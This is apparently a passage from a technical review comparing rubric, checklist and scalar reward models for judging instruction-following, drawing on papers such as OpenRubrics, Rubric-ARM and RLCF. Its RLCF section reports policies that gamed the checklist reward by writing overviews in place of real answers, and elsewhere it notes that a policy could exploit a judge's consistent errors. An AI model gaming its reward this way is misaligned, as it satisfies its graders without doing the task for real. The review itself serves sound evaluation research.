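The checklist helps most clearly when instructions conflict. In one example, the system prompt asks for a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user then asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark gives the system prompt priority, but most judges prefer answers that obey the user. On the 50 instructions from the same source as this example, GLM-4.6 had a ranking score of −0.57 and the Skywork model −0.49, both far worse than chance. The checklist removes the conflict by listing only the system prompt's demands. With it, strong judges do about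 as well on instructions with system prompts as on single requests.

But better rankings didn't lead to better choices. Wen and colleagues took 300 fresh instructions, had a model write eight answers to each, and let judges pick the best. GLM-4.6's picks followed 83.7% of their constraints on average without a checklist and 81.7% with one. Eight of the 12 judges tested both ways did slightly better without the checklist. Ties for the top checklist score are a likely reason, because Wen and colleagues averaged the quality of tied answers, whereas pairwise comparisons can still separate them. The differences are also small. The picks of the best and worst judges, with or without a checklist, were only about 6 points apart.

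### Which constraints judges get wrong

Judges generally did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a poem of 15 lines or output in JSON. They had more trouble with style and "situation" constraints, the latter requiring the answer to fit a scenario or a persona, such as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and humans was also widest there. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes/no verdicts may be too crude for such constraints.

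Judges also did better with a single constraint, or with several that apply at once, than with chains of tasks that each have their own constraints. They struggled with conditions, such as "describe the painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese", where the judge first has to work out which language the instruction requires. Their rankings got worse as the number of constraints grew, and when stronger models had written the answers. The second effect matters for training, because a policy becomes harder to judge as it improves.

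Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, also found personas difficult. They tested judges on 3,486 individual criteria, and four judges scored between 71.1% and 81.6% on those about a role or persona. They describe format structure as consistently difficult too, but only relative to other demands on form, such as quantity limits. GPT-4o scored lower on format structure (66.8%) than overall (71.2%), while o3-mini scored higher (84.9% against 81.4%). So when strict formats are listed as criteria, not every judge is especially weak on them, and a program can often check them instead.

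### How a judge that reasons in words can still err

Miscounting is the easiest error to demonstrate. In an example from *The Metanym Game* (2026), five language models reported lengths from 79 to 120 words for the same text. Claude Opus 4.5 put the length at about 120 words and found it comparable to the reference texts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 79 and marked the text down as too short. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example where the letter "O" had to appear at least 40 times. The paper's 8-billion-parameter judge wrote a short program, found that both answers failed and chose correctly between them, while a judge of the same size that reasoned only in text got it wrong. These two examples show that judges can miscount, but not how often they do.

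Judge models may also favor polished answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In some, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Scalar and generative reward models picked the better answer in about 44% to 50% of pairs, no better than chance, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 40.2%. But the collection also includes pairs with complex instructions or faulty reasoning, so polish can't explain all the errors. Polish is an even less likely explanation for the low ranking scores on IF-RewardBench, because Wen and colleagues removed pairs in which the worse answer was better written, and the better answer was longer in 49% of the remaining pairs.

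The RubricBench paper also claims that generative judges often settle on a verdict and then invent criticisms to justify it. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it, and other results suggest that reasoning improves at least some verdicts. When Wen and colleagues turned off GLM-4.6's extended reasoning, its ranking score with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284. In Pan and colleagues' tests, asking for a rationale before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on single criteria from 75.5% to 82.2%, on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. If the rationale merely defended a verdict the model had already reached, asking for it shouldn't help. Judges could still reach some verdicts before they reason, and a direct test would compare a judge's leaning before reasoning with its verdict afterwards.

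Reasoning doesn't always make verdicts more stable, though. In one *MCJudgeBench* test, the judge answers the same question five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 14.1% of constraints with reasoning turned on, compared with 2.9% with it off.

Finally, a judge might skip a constraint, especially in a long list. Pan and colleagues compared judging a whole checklist in one pass with judging each criterion in a separate call. With reasoning, separate calls raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. They suggest that judges overlook items in long lists, but they didn't count the overlooked items.

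The size of the improvement is also uncertain. To build the benchmark, Pan and colleagues had four models mark whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which they disagreed, so each remaining criterion is one that at least one model got wrong. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, which probably inflates its 12-point gain. The 7-point gain for Qwen2.5-32B, which was not among them, is more reliable. Language models also supplied the final labels, which matched human verdicts on 85% of a sample of 160. Wen and colleagues had their judges mark the whole checklist at once, so separate calls might have raised the scores. They chose the single pass because it is more efficient, and they cite evidence from *IF-CRITIC* that it suits large reasoning models.

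### How missed violations add up

A rubric tells the judge what to check, but the same kind of model still decides whether the answer meets each item. Suppose a rubric has seven items, an answer has a 25% chance of breaking each one, and the judge misses 20% of violations but never raises a false alarm. The chance of a missed violation on any one item is then only 5%. The chance of at least one among the seven is

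$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$$

The answers with full marks are the ones that training reinforces most. If the judge misses a share m of violations, the proportion of these answers that really follow all seven items is

$$\left(\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25\,m}\right)^7$$

The fraction in brackets is the chance that an item marked as followed really is. It stays fairly high even for a poor judge, but its seventh power drops quickly:

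| Violations missed | Items marked "followed" that are broken | Answers with full marks that break at least one item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 21% |
| 20% | 6% | 36% |
| 30% | 9% | 49% |
| 50% | 14% | 66% |

Wen and colleagues don't report misses separately from false alarms. If Gemini-3-Pro makes equal numbers of both, its F1 of 0.681 means it misses about 32% of violations, slightly more than in the third row. The calculation assumes that violations and errors are independent. Real ones probably cluster, which would make the accumulation less severe. A policy that rarely breaks constraints would also give the judge fewer violations to miss. If it broke each constraint only 5% of the time and the judge missed 20% of violations, about 7% of the answers with full marks would break at least one constraint.

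False alarms also accumulate across constraints. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of followed constraints gives a fully compliant answer full marks only 70% of the time, which is especially harmful when the reward is all-or-nothing.

Pan and colleagues show how much such errors can change a total score. They had three judges mark the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B, each applying the whole checklist in one call without reasoning. GPT-5.1 gave the answers 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%. When the three judges reasoned and marked each criterion in a separate call, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

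Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps some models. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's ranking score with the checklist from 0.422 to 0.484, and nine votes did no better. Qwen-3-32B scored 0.285 with a single vote and never rose above 0.298 with more. Voting only corrects errors that vary between runs, so most of Qwen-3-32B's errors are probably consistent, and a policy in training could learn to exploit them.

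## OpenRubrics: the claim that rubrics catch what other reward models miss

*OpenRubrics*, by Liu and colleagues, illustrates its claim about rubrics with a prompt from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, that asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The first answer is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. The second starts with a fierce young woman, breaks off into what looks like a multiple-choice question, and then turns to someone called Lily, with paragraph breaks in between. RRM-7B, a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters, wrote that both answers kept to the limit and chose the second because it had more detail. JudgeLRM, another generative model of that size, also chose the second, judging it more vivid. Rubric-RM, Liu and colleagues' own model, listed the limit as a hard rule and rejected the second answer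 for breaking it.

Liu and colleagues say that the two rival models missed the constraint and favoured the longer answer. This may be true of JudgeLRM, whose quoted reasoning doesn't mention the paragraph limit. But RRM-7B did check the limit and got it wrong. A rubric can prompt a judge to check the limit, but it's less obvious how it would help a judge that already checks and miscounts.

The order of the answers might also explain the mistake. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, tested the judges on PPE-IFEval, a set of answer pairs for prompts with checkable constraints. RRM-7B chose correctly in 75.8% of pairs in one order and 29.6% when the order was reversed. Rubric-RM's accuracy changed by less than 4 points. In the character example, both rivals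 chose the answer shown second, and a single run can't distinguish a preference for length from one for position.

### How Rubric-RM writes and uses a rubric

Rubric-RM consists of two copies of Qwen-3-8B: a generator that writes a rubric for the prompt, and a judge that uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Liu and colleagues trained them on 35,700 instructions and 85,600 pairs of answers from six public collections. Each pair has a label for the better answer, and the rubrics are synthetic.

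GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics. It received a prompt with two or more answers, ranked from best to worst, and first turned every explicit requirement in the prompt into a hard rule. It then looked for specific differences between the better and worse answers and restated each one as a principle that would apply to any topic. Liu and colleagues call this contrastive rubric generation. In their example, the task is to negate "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The hard rule is to put the sentence in the negative. Comparing the answers adds two principles, to preserve the original meaning while negating it and to keep the grammatical structure.

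Contrasting answers mainly helps the rubric writer identify principles. The rubric writer can find a paragraph limit in the prompt without seeing any answers, and Liu and colleagues describe hard rules as typically easy to extract. So the contrast, the most original step in their method, should matter least for strict format constraints.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 mini also forbid criteria that mention particular names, numbers or facts. Taken literally, this would rule out "exactly two paragraphs", but the rubrics in the published examples keep such details in their hard rules. Because of the ban, a principle like "support claims with relevant details" leaves the judge to work out which details are relevant. *QUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar contrastive prompt but requires each criterion to contain all the specifics that a grader needs.

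Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. A judge model, listed in the appendix as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, uses each rubric to predict which answer in each pair is better. They keep a rubric only if the predictions match the known labels in at least half of the pairs for that prompt, and then discard the pairs where the prediction was wrong. For example, four ranked answers make six pairs, so a rubric that leads to four correct predictions is kept with those four pairs. If there are only two answers, the judge has to predict the one known preference correctly for the rubric to be kept.

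The filter removes rubrics that lead the judge to the wrong answer, but it can't show that a rubric is complete. If the preferred answer is also better written, a rubric that omits the word limit will pass. A useless rubric may pass too, because the judge can often find the better answer without help. Without a rubric, the same Gemini model agrees with 70.3% of the human preferences in HelpSteer3. Liu and colleagues don't report how much worse Rubric-RM would be without the filter.

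The generator then learns to write the surviving rubrics from the prompt alone, so once it is trained, a developer can store a rubric and reuse it for every answer to the same prompt. The judge learns to reproduce the larger model's reasoning and choice.

#### The gatekeeper

Rubric-RM's judge first picks a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion it can check objectively, such as a word or paragraph limit. It then checks both answers against every criterion and names a winner, without adding up weighted verdicts. These steps come from the prompt used to generate the judge's training examples. That prompt mentions "simple rules" for choosing the winner but doesn't include any, so the judge decides how much the gatekeeper counts.

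In the character example, the judge followed its instruction about priorities by calling the paragraph limit the most verifiable constraint and choosing accordingly. Rubric-RM's success there may therefore be due as much to that instruction as to having a rubric. A gatekeeper also prevents good prose from outweighing a forbidden comma, which can happen in a weighted sum. But each comparison has only one gatekeeper, so if a prompt demands three bullets and no commas, one of these rules has to be weighed alongside the principles.

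### How accurate it is

The table shows some of the accuracy results, in per cent. For FollowBench and InfoBench, Liu and colleagues sampled pairs of answers in which one meets all the constraints and the other breaks some, so guessing would score 50%. "Precise IF" is the precise-instruction subset of RewardBench 2. The average covers ten tests, several of which measure general quality. The last row is Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in their follow-up.

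| Judge | FollowBench | InfoBench | PPE-IFEval | Precise IF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 79.8 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 53.8 |
| RRM-7B | 65.5 | 68.2 | 51.0 | 10.0 | 57.8 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen-2.5 version) | 56.3 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 20.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, untrained, with its own rubrics | 71.3 | 74.3 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 57.7 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 76.1 | 80.8 | 67.0 | 34.4 | 70.1 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, five votes | 81.5 | 83.8 | 70.8 | 40.0 | 73.0 |
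| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no rubric | 81.7 | 72.9 | 59.2 | 13.2 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rubrics by GPT-4.1 mini | 83.2 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 71.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 85.7 | 86.1 | 70.8 | 41.9 | 74.8 |

Rubric-RM-8B averages 70.1%, which is 8.4 points above RM-R1-7B, the best rival of similar size. The 4-billion-parameter version still averages 68.4%. Liu and colleagues highlight scores of 81.5% on FollowBench and 83.8% on InfoBench, but these come from a majority vote over five runs. A single run scores 76.1% on FollowBench, below JudgeLRM's 79.8%.

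#### Reading the low scores on Precise IF

The judges in the table compare only two answers at a time, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they combine these comparisons on Precise IF, where each item has four answers. Every judge of 7 or 8 billion parameters without their training scores below 25%, which is chance for best-of-four scoring. Most likely, then, the compliant answer has to win all three of its comparisons, as in the *Open Rubric System* protocol, and chance is 12.5%. If the comparisons are independent, a score of s corresponds to an accuracy per comparison of

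$$a = s^{1/3}$$

On this reading, Gemini without a rubric gets 51% of comparisons right, so it can hardly tell a compliant answer from a rule-breaking one. With a rubric it gets 75%, and Rubric-RM-8B gets 70%. Rubric-RM-8B is clearly better than chance, but in about two thirds of the items it still prefers at least one rule-breaking answer to the compliant one.

Scores on the subset also seem sensitive to the set-up. When Xu and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen-3-8B with its own rubrics, it scored 21.9% instead of 8.1%, while its average over all ten tests changed by only about a point. Rubric-RM's training added either 26 points or 12, depending on which run is the baseline.

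### Do the rubrics explain the gain?

The two Gemini rows come closest to testing rubrics on their own, because the same model judges with and without them. Its average rises by 6.4 points with rubrics, but the improvement is very uneven. Precise IF rises by 29.3 points and Focus, the RewardBench 2 subset on staying on topic, by 16.2. Accuracy on the other eight tests rises by only 2.3 points on average, and on one of them, ordinary chat, it falls by 10 points.

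The PPE-IFEval score rises by only 1.8 points, although the benchmark's prompts also contain constraints that a program can check. If rubrics reliably helped a judge detect broken format rules, the score should have risen much more. Perhaps most of the pairs require counting, which a rubric doesn't make easier, but Liu and colleagues don't break down the results by constraint.

Even this comparison changes more than the rubric. GPT-4.1 mini writes the criteria, so a second model contributes to the judgement. If the version with rubrics uses the gatekeeper prompt, the judge's instructions probably differ too. Telling Gemini to check limits and formats first, without giving it a rubric, might produce part of the same gain.

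The 8.4-point lead over RM-R1-7B is even weaker evidence for rubrics, because RM-R1 uses them too. A different Liu and colleagues, in their survey of reward models, describe RM-R1 as applying rubrics it generates itself. *CDRRM* (2026), which builds on the OpenRubrics data, also lists both RM-R1 and Rubric-RM as rubric-based models. The lead therefore comes from comparing two ways of training a judge that writes rubrics. It also reflects different starting models, since the better version of RM-R1-7B is built on Qwen-2.5 and Rubric-RM on the newer Qwen-3.

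Comparing Rubric-RM with the untrained Qwen-3-8B avoids the second problem. The rise from 57.7% to 70.1% shows that training helps a great deal, and that asking a model of this size to write and apply a rubric isn't enough. But both versions use rubrics, so the comparison can't show how much the rubrics themselves contribute. The missing comparison is with a Qwen-3-8B judge trained on the same 85,600 pairs to choose the better answer without writing criteria first. If that judge also reached 70%, the improvement would be due to the data rather than the rubrics.

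#### Training data that programs labelled

The training data itself may teach a judge to catch format violations. One of the six collections, Synthetic-IF, consists of prompts with constraints that programs can verify. An answer is labeled preferred if it passes every check and rejected if it fails any. Ordinary preference data may lack such pairs, where breaking a rule decides the label. Training on them rewards a judge for looking for violations, with or without a rubric, and would do the same for a scalar model.

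Liu and colleagues don't state clearly how much of this collection was used to train Rubric-RM. They name the science-related part as the default training data in one place, but elsewhere describe a science-trained model as a separate version for medical tests. The general version was probably trained on the checked pairs, but that is an inference.

### The comparison with scalar models

Liu and colleagues conclude from the FollowBench and InfoBench results that "rubrics capture nuanced constraints better than scalar reward models". Their accuracy table includes no scalar reward models. The baselines they mention alongside this claim, JudgeLRM and RRM, both write out reasoning before they choose. Scalar models appear only later, in a separate test where Liu and colleagues train policies on the preferences of different reward models.

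On strict format constraints, however, published Precise IF scores are higher for scalar models than for Rubric-RM-8B. Scalar models' scores are comparable here because they are the same under either protocol. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-Instruct scored 44.4%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M scored 67.8%, almost twice Rubric-RM-8B's score. Liu and colleagues evidently trusted this Skywork model, since they used it with another reward model to rank answers for the scientific and medical parts of their training data.

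For nuanced constraints, however, the claim has some support from other work. On IF-RewardBench, even an untrained Qwen-3-8B with a checklist ranked answers somewhat better than the smaller-data version of that Skywork model. But Wen and colleagues gave their judges the checklist, whereas Rubric-RM has to write its own.

A fair test would evaluate scalar and rubric-based models on the same FollowBench and InfoBench pairs. *CDRRM* includes five scalar models among its baselines, but it compares them on RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third general benchmark. To find out what rubrics contribute, someone would also have to train a scalar model on the OpenRubrics pairs.

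### How often the failure happens

The character example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but PPE-IFEval gives a rough idea. The rubric-based model, Rubric-RM-8B, did better than RRM-7B but still chose the wrong answer in 33% of those pairs, compared with 49% for RRM-7B.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, Rubric-RM makes nearly the reverse of RRM-7B's mistake. The prompt asks for an enthusiastic explanation of Nextcloud, a file-storage program, in exactly two paragraphs, with the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Both answers have two paragraphs, but the second lacks "open-source". Rubric-RM generated a rubric of 12 criteria that included the paragraph count and the keywords. Its judge then incorrectly counted three paragraphs in the first answer, rejected it for failing the gatekeeper criterion, and chose the answer with the missing keyword.

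The rubric specified the right check here, but the verifier carried it out incorrectly. The gatekeeper made the error more serious, because an imaginary violation of the top-priority rule outweighed a real violation of another hard rule. Xu and colleagues say they picked this example at random from a benchmark. It is only one example, but it shows that a rubric doesn't eliminate the kind of miscounting that RRM-7B displayed.

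A second example from Liu and colleagues involves demands that are less mechanical. The prompt asks whether capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air is a significant financial venture, and requires a quotation from a recent source with its publication date. One version of RM-R1-7B rejected the better answer for omitting the date, although the answer gave it as 16 May 2024. Rubric-RM chose correctly, for a reason unrelated to the date. Its judge found that the other answer didn't state explicitly whether carbon capture is a significant venture. That answer had called the technology promising and potentially viable, so it is debatable whether it broke the rule. Separating such a demand from the rest makes the judge's decision easier to inspect, but the decision still requires judgement.

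### Limits that the authors state

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the preference data and the models that produced them, especially for subjective or culturally sensitive criteria. They also note that Rubric-RM only compares two answers. It can't score a single answer, so using it in an algorithm like GRPO, which needs a reward for each answer, takes an extra step. They mostly tested it in offline training, where the preference pairs exist before the policy starts to learn. A policy that keeps producing new answers in response to the reward might behave differently.

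### Rubric-ARM: training the generator and the judge in turn

In Rubric-RM, the generator and the judge learn separately by imitation, so nothing in training corrects the generator when its rubric leads the judge to the wrong answer. Rubric-ARM adds this feedback. Xu and colleagues also start with imitation, but then run three rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO on the general part of the OpenRubrics data.

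Each round has two stages. The generator first stays fixed while the judge learns, earning a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred answer, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion before it decides. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator learns. The generator's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge, using the rubric, picks the preferred answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

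This favours rubrics the judge can use but doesn't directly favour complete ones. A generator isn't penalised for leaving out a word limit if the judge picks the right answer on other grounds.

Xu and colleagues train the judge first because the generator's reward depends on it. If the judge is unreliable, a good rubric can earn a reward of 0 and a bad one a reward of 1. They also argue that the generator's training signal is noisier because it varies with both the judge's errors and the rubric the generator writes. Fixing the rubric removes the second source. Their proof relies on an assumption, which they consider mild, about the relative size of the two models' updates.

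Rubric-ARM averages 74.8%, against 70.1% for Rubric-RM. Scores rise on most of the instruction-following tests, including from 76.1% to 85.7% on FollowBench and from 80.8% to 86.1% on InfoBench. The Precise IF score rises from 34.4% to 41.9%, or about 12 more items out of 160, but is still below that of Malik and colleagues' scalar model of the same size. Rubric-ARM also handled the Nextcloud pair correctly, counting the paragraphs accurately and identifying the missing keyword.

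Scores on Precise IF depend heavily on the training procedure. Training the generator before the judge lowers the score from 41.9% to 24.4%, and removing the format reward lowers it to 25.6%, while scores on FollowBench and InfoBench barely change. Xu and colleagues interpret the second drop as evidence that the format reward keeps the judge from skipping criteria. But the gaps narrow when each version votes five times, with scores of 46.2% for the full method, 39.4% with the order reversed and 43.8% without the format reward. Since voting only removes errors that vary from run to run, both choices seem to help mainly by making verdicts steadier. This matters a lot on Precise IF because the right answer has to win three comparisons in a row.

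Xu and colleagues also tried Rubric-ARM in online training, which Liu and colleagues had not done. For each prompt, the policy writes one reference answer and several others. The judge compares each of the others with the reference in both orders, and the answer scores 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. The pairwise comparisons thus produce individual rewards, and using both orders limits the effect of an answer's position on the judgment.

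Under strict scoring, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed every instruction in 72.5% of IFEval prompts before GRPO, 76.2% after GRPO with Rubric-ARM, and 73.6% after GRPO with RM-R1. The difference between the two trained policies is about 14 of 541 prompts, which slightly favours Rubric-ARM's training method. Because both reward models write their own rubrics, the comparison doesn't show whether a judge needs a rubric at all.

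## Checklist feedback against reward models: training one model on each

To measure what a checklist adds to training, researchers need to train several copies of one model and vary only the source of the reward. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions fairly well, on pairs of its own answers. Each run used a different reward source to decide which answer was better. The sources were two reward models, a large language model acting as a judge, and the same judge working through a checklist. They call the last version reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF).

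### How RLCF labels a pair

An RLCF checklist is a set of yes/no questions about an answer, which should be acceptable exactly when every reply is yes. The simplest approach, which Viswanathan and colleagues call the direct method, is to ask a language model to turn the prompt into questions. In their own method, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads these answers, which vary in quality, and lists the ways an answer could go wrong, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. Unlike the contrastive method in OpenRubrics, this method doesn't need ranked answers. The dataset, WildChecklists, covers 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

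The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 InFoBench instructions, preferring the failure-based checklist in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. On all 500 InFoBench instructions, GPT-4o also tended to prefer the failure-based checklists. However, it rated them slightly less comprehensive than the direct ones, while the researchers found them more comprehensive.

To make training pairs, the policy answers each prompt twice. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, 25 times per item so that the scores can be averaged. If single scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 25 would have a standard deviation of 3.

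The judge has to score one checklist item and ignore the rest. Its instructions give the example of a request for a vegan meat substitute, with an explanation that is both factually detailed and funny. A detailed answer without a joke still gets 100 for factual detail.

When a program can check an item exactly, the 72-billion-parameter model also writes a short Python function for it. The item's score is the average of the function's result, either 0 or 100, and the judge's score, so the function determines only half of it. If the function finds a forbidden comma but the judge gives 80, the item scores 40.

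In early experiments, the trained policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview of a wedding speech, for example, could earn a yes to questions about the couple's first meeting and a joke about the groom just by mentioning them. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking, so they added an item to every checklist with the maximum weight of 100. It asks whether the answer addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone. They don't say how often the overviews occurred or how well the new item suppressed them.

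The reward is the weighted mean of the item scores. Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and the answer with the higher reward becomes the chosen one. Because they select pairs by a single item but label them by the total, a pair can enter the training data over a comma and still teach the policy to use commas. Take the summary in three bullets without commas, and suppose that both answers have three bullets. The answer with a comma trails by 65 points on that item, but it leads by 25 on accuracy, by 40 on suiting the reader and by 15 on the universal item. With a weight of 80 for suiting the reader and 100 for each of the other four items, its overall lead is

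$$\frac{100(-65) + 100(0) + 100(25) + 80(40) + 100(15)}{480} \approx 1.5$$

These scores are invented, but they follow the paper's rule, and DPO would treat the answer with the comma as the better one.

### What the policies learned

The main scalar baseline is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the older models that struggled with precise instructions in RewardBench 2. The other reward model, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and combines several learned rewards into one score. For both reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gap in reward. The "plain judge" uses the same 72-billion-parameter model, nearly the same prompt and the same 25 samples, but gives one overall score without a checklist. In the UltraFeedback run, that model rated every answer on four fixed qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

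The last row of the table comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the same starting model with Rubric-RM. The other figures are from the July 2025 preprint of the RLCF paper. IFEval scores are per prompt, and FollowBench scores are hard satisfaction rates. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to a general request over a GPT-4 model's answer.

| Reward source | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
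|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | – | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Plain judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Direct checklists | 69.5 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
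| Rubric-RM | 73.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | – | 52.9 | 47.0 |

UltraFeedback's FollowBench score is missing because the preprint's figures are inconsistent. The preprint gives an average of 72.6, but the scores for the five levels average 70.1, and three of those scores are identical to the plain judge's.

#### Strict formats

On strict IFEval, RLCF gained 0.1 points, or one prompt out of 541. Training with Skywork made the policy fail 24 more prompts than before, compared with 19 more for the plain judge and 12 more for ArmoRM. On the strictest measure, then, the benefit of checklists was mostly avoiding a loss.

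Part of the loss may come from the training data rather than the reward. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers, without any reward, and its strict score fell to 64.1. Ordinary chat requests probably contain few exact format rules, so almost any training on them could make the model worse at following such rules.

The Skywork policy fails 42 prompts under strict scoring that it passes under loose scoring, compared with 14 for the starting model and 25 for the RLCF policy. Under loose scoring, the Skywork policy even does slightly better than the starting model. This suggests that training changed how it presents answers, perhaps by adding a friendly opening line or bold text that loose scoring ignores, while its ability to follow the rules themselves stayed much the same. RM-Bench similarly found that scalar reward models of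 that generation favored elaborate formatting. Such additions matter little to most readers, but they can break software that expects only the requested format.

Viswanathan and colleagues say that all the models they trained showed moderate variance on IFEval, so slight differences are likely to be noise. They were discussing a different comparison, but the same caution applies here. RLCF's one extra prompt is not evidence of a real difference, and Rubric-RM's eight may not be either, but Skywork's 24 are harder to attribute to noise.

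#### Demands on content

Both scalar models improved results on InFoBench, where many constraints require judgement. Skywork raised the score by 3.9 points, ArmoRM by 5.4 and RLCF by 6.0. When Liu and colleagues re-ran the published RLCF policy, it scored 81.5, below the printed scores of both scalar runs. They also give 76.0 in brackets for the starting model, presumably from their own run. If so, their set-up produces slightly lower scores overall, and RLCF still gains 5.5 points. Either way, the InFoBench results give no good reason to prefer the checklist to ArmoRM, and they show that a policy can learn nuanced constraints from a single learned score.

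On FollowBench, by contrast, RLCF raised the hard satisfaction rate by 3.9 points, while both scalar models lowered it. RLCF's largest gain came on instructions with five constraints, from 54.4% to 61.8%. The Skywork policy lost most on instructions with a single constraint, where it fell from 87.4% to 79.6%, and with five constraints it did 2 points better than the starting model. One might expect the opposite pattern, since a scalar model has to combine more demands into one number when there are more constraints.

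Viswanathan and colleagues also break the FollowBench results down by type of constraint:

| Policy | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| After Skywork | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| After ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| After RLCF | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

On format, both scalar models improved the policy, and RLCF beat Skywork by only 1.3 points. The checklist's advantage is in content constraints, which narrow the scope of an open question. One example is a question about how solid US economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision, with the added requirement that the answer also consider inflation. A fluent answer about growth and employment could easily leave inflation out.

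The samples are small. The reported percentages are consistent with 150 format instructions and 125 content instructions. If those counts are right, RLCF beat Skywork by two instructions on format and 17 on content, and beat the starting model by eight on content. Still, rubrics helped most in this test with demands that no program can check, which weakens the case for recommending them mainly as a fix for broken formats.

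Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklist feedback makes the policy attend to the whole instruction, whereas other rewards let it attend to only part of it. That would explain the gain on content. They don't test this directly, for instance by checking whether policies trained on checklist feedback drop the last demand in a prompt less often.

### Is the checklist responsible?

The plain judge is the best control in the experiment, and the OpenRubrics accuracy tests lacked a control like it for Rubric-RM. It has the same size and knowledge as the judge in RLCF, but the policy trained on its feedback scores lower than RLCF's policy by 8 points on InFoBench, 5 on FollowBench and nearly 4 on strict IFEval. It also scores below the starting model on all three benchmarks. A bigger judge is therefore not enough to explain RLCF's results.

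One of the paper's examples, a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, suggests what goes wrong. The first answer is correct, and the second breaks down into fragments of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge model gave both answers 100, even after averaging 25 scores. With a checklist that asks whether the translation is accurate and complete, the same model gave the first 95.2 and the second 0.

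Skywork also got this pair right. In another example, two good sentences use the word "dense", as the prompt requires, but Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. If a reward source scores two equally good answers far apart, the pair is likely to stay in the training data, and the policy learns an accidental preference about wording. The checklist judge's difference of 0.7 would probably put the pair among the 60% that RLCF discards. Viswanathan and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often either reward source makes this kind of error.

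RLCF also differs from the plain judge in that it uses checking programs and gets several times as much judging, since it collects 25 scores for each checklist item while the plain judge gives 25 for the whole answer. The rule for selecting pairs seems to matter less. When Viswanathan and colleagues discarded 20% or 40% of pairs, selecting by the total score worked about as well as selecting by a single item.

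The UltraFeedback run is a rough test of whether the criteria need to fit the prompt. The policy trained on its four fixed qualities scored 80.0 on InFoBench, above the plain judge's 76.1 but well below RLCF's 84.1, and the training did nothing to protect performance on strict formats. The comparison isn't exact, because UltraFeedback uses a scale from 1 to 5 and the researchers trained that policy with a slightly different learning rate, which they found gave a stronger result.

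#### Direct checklists

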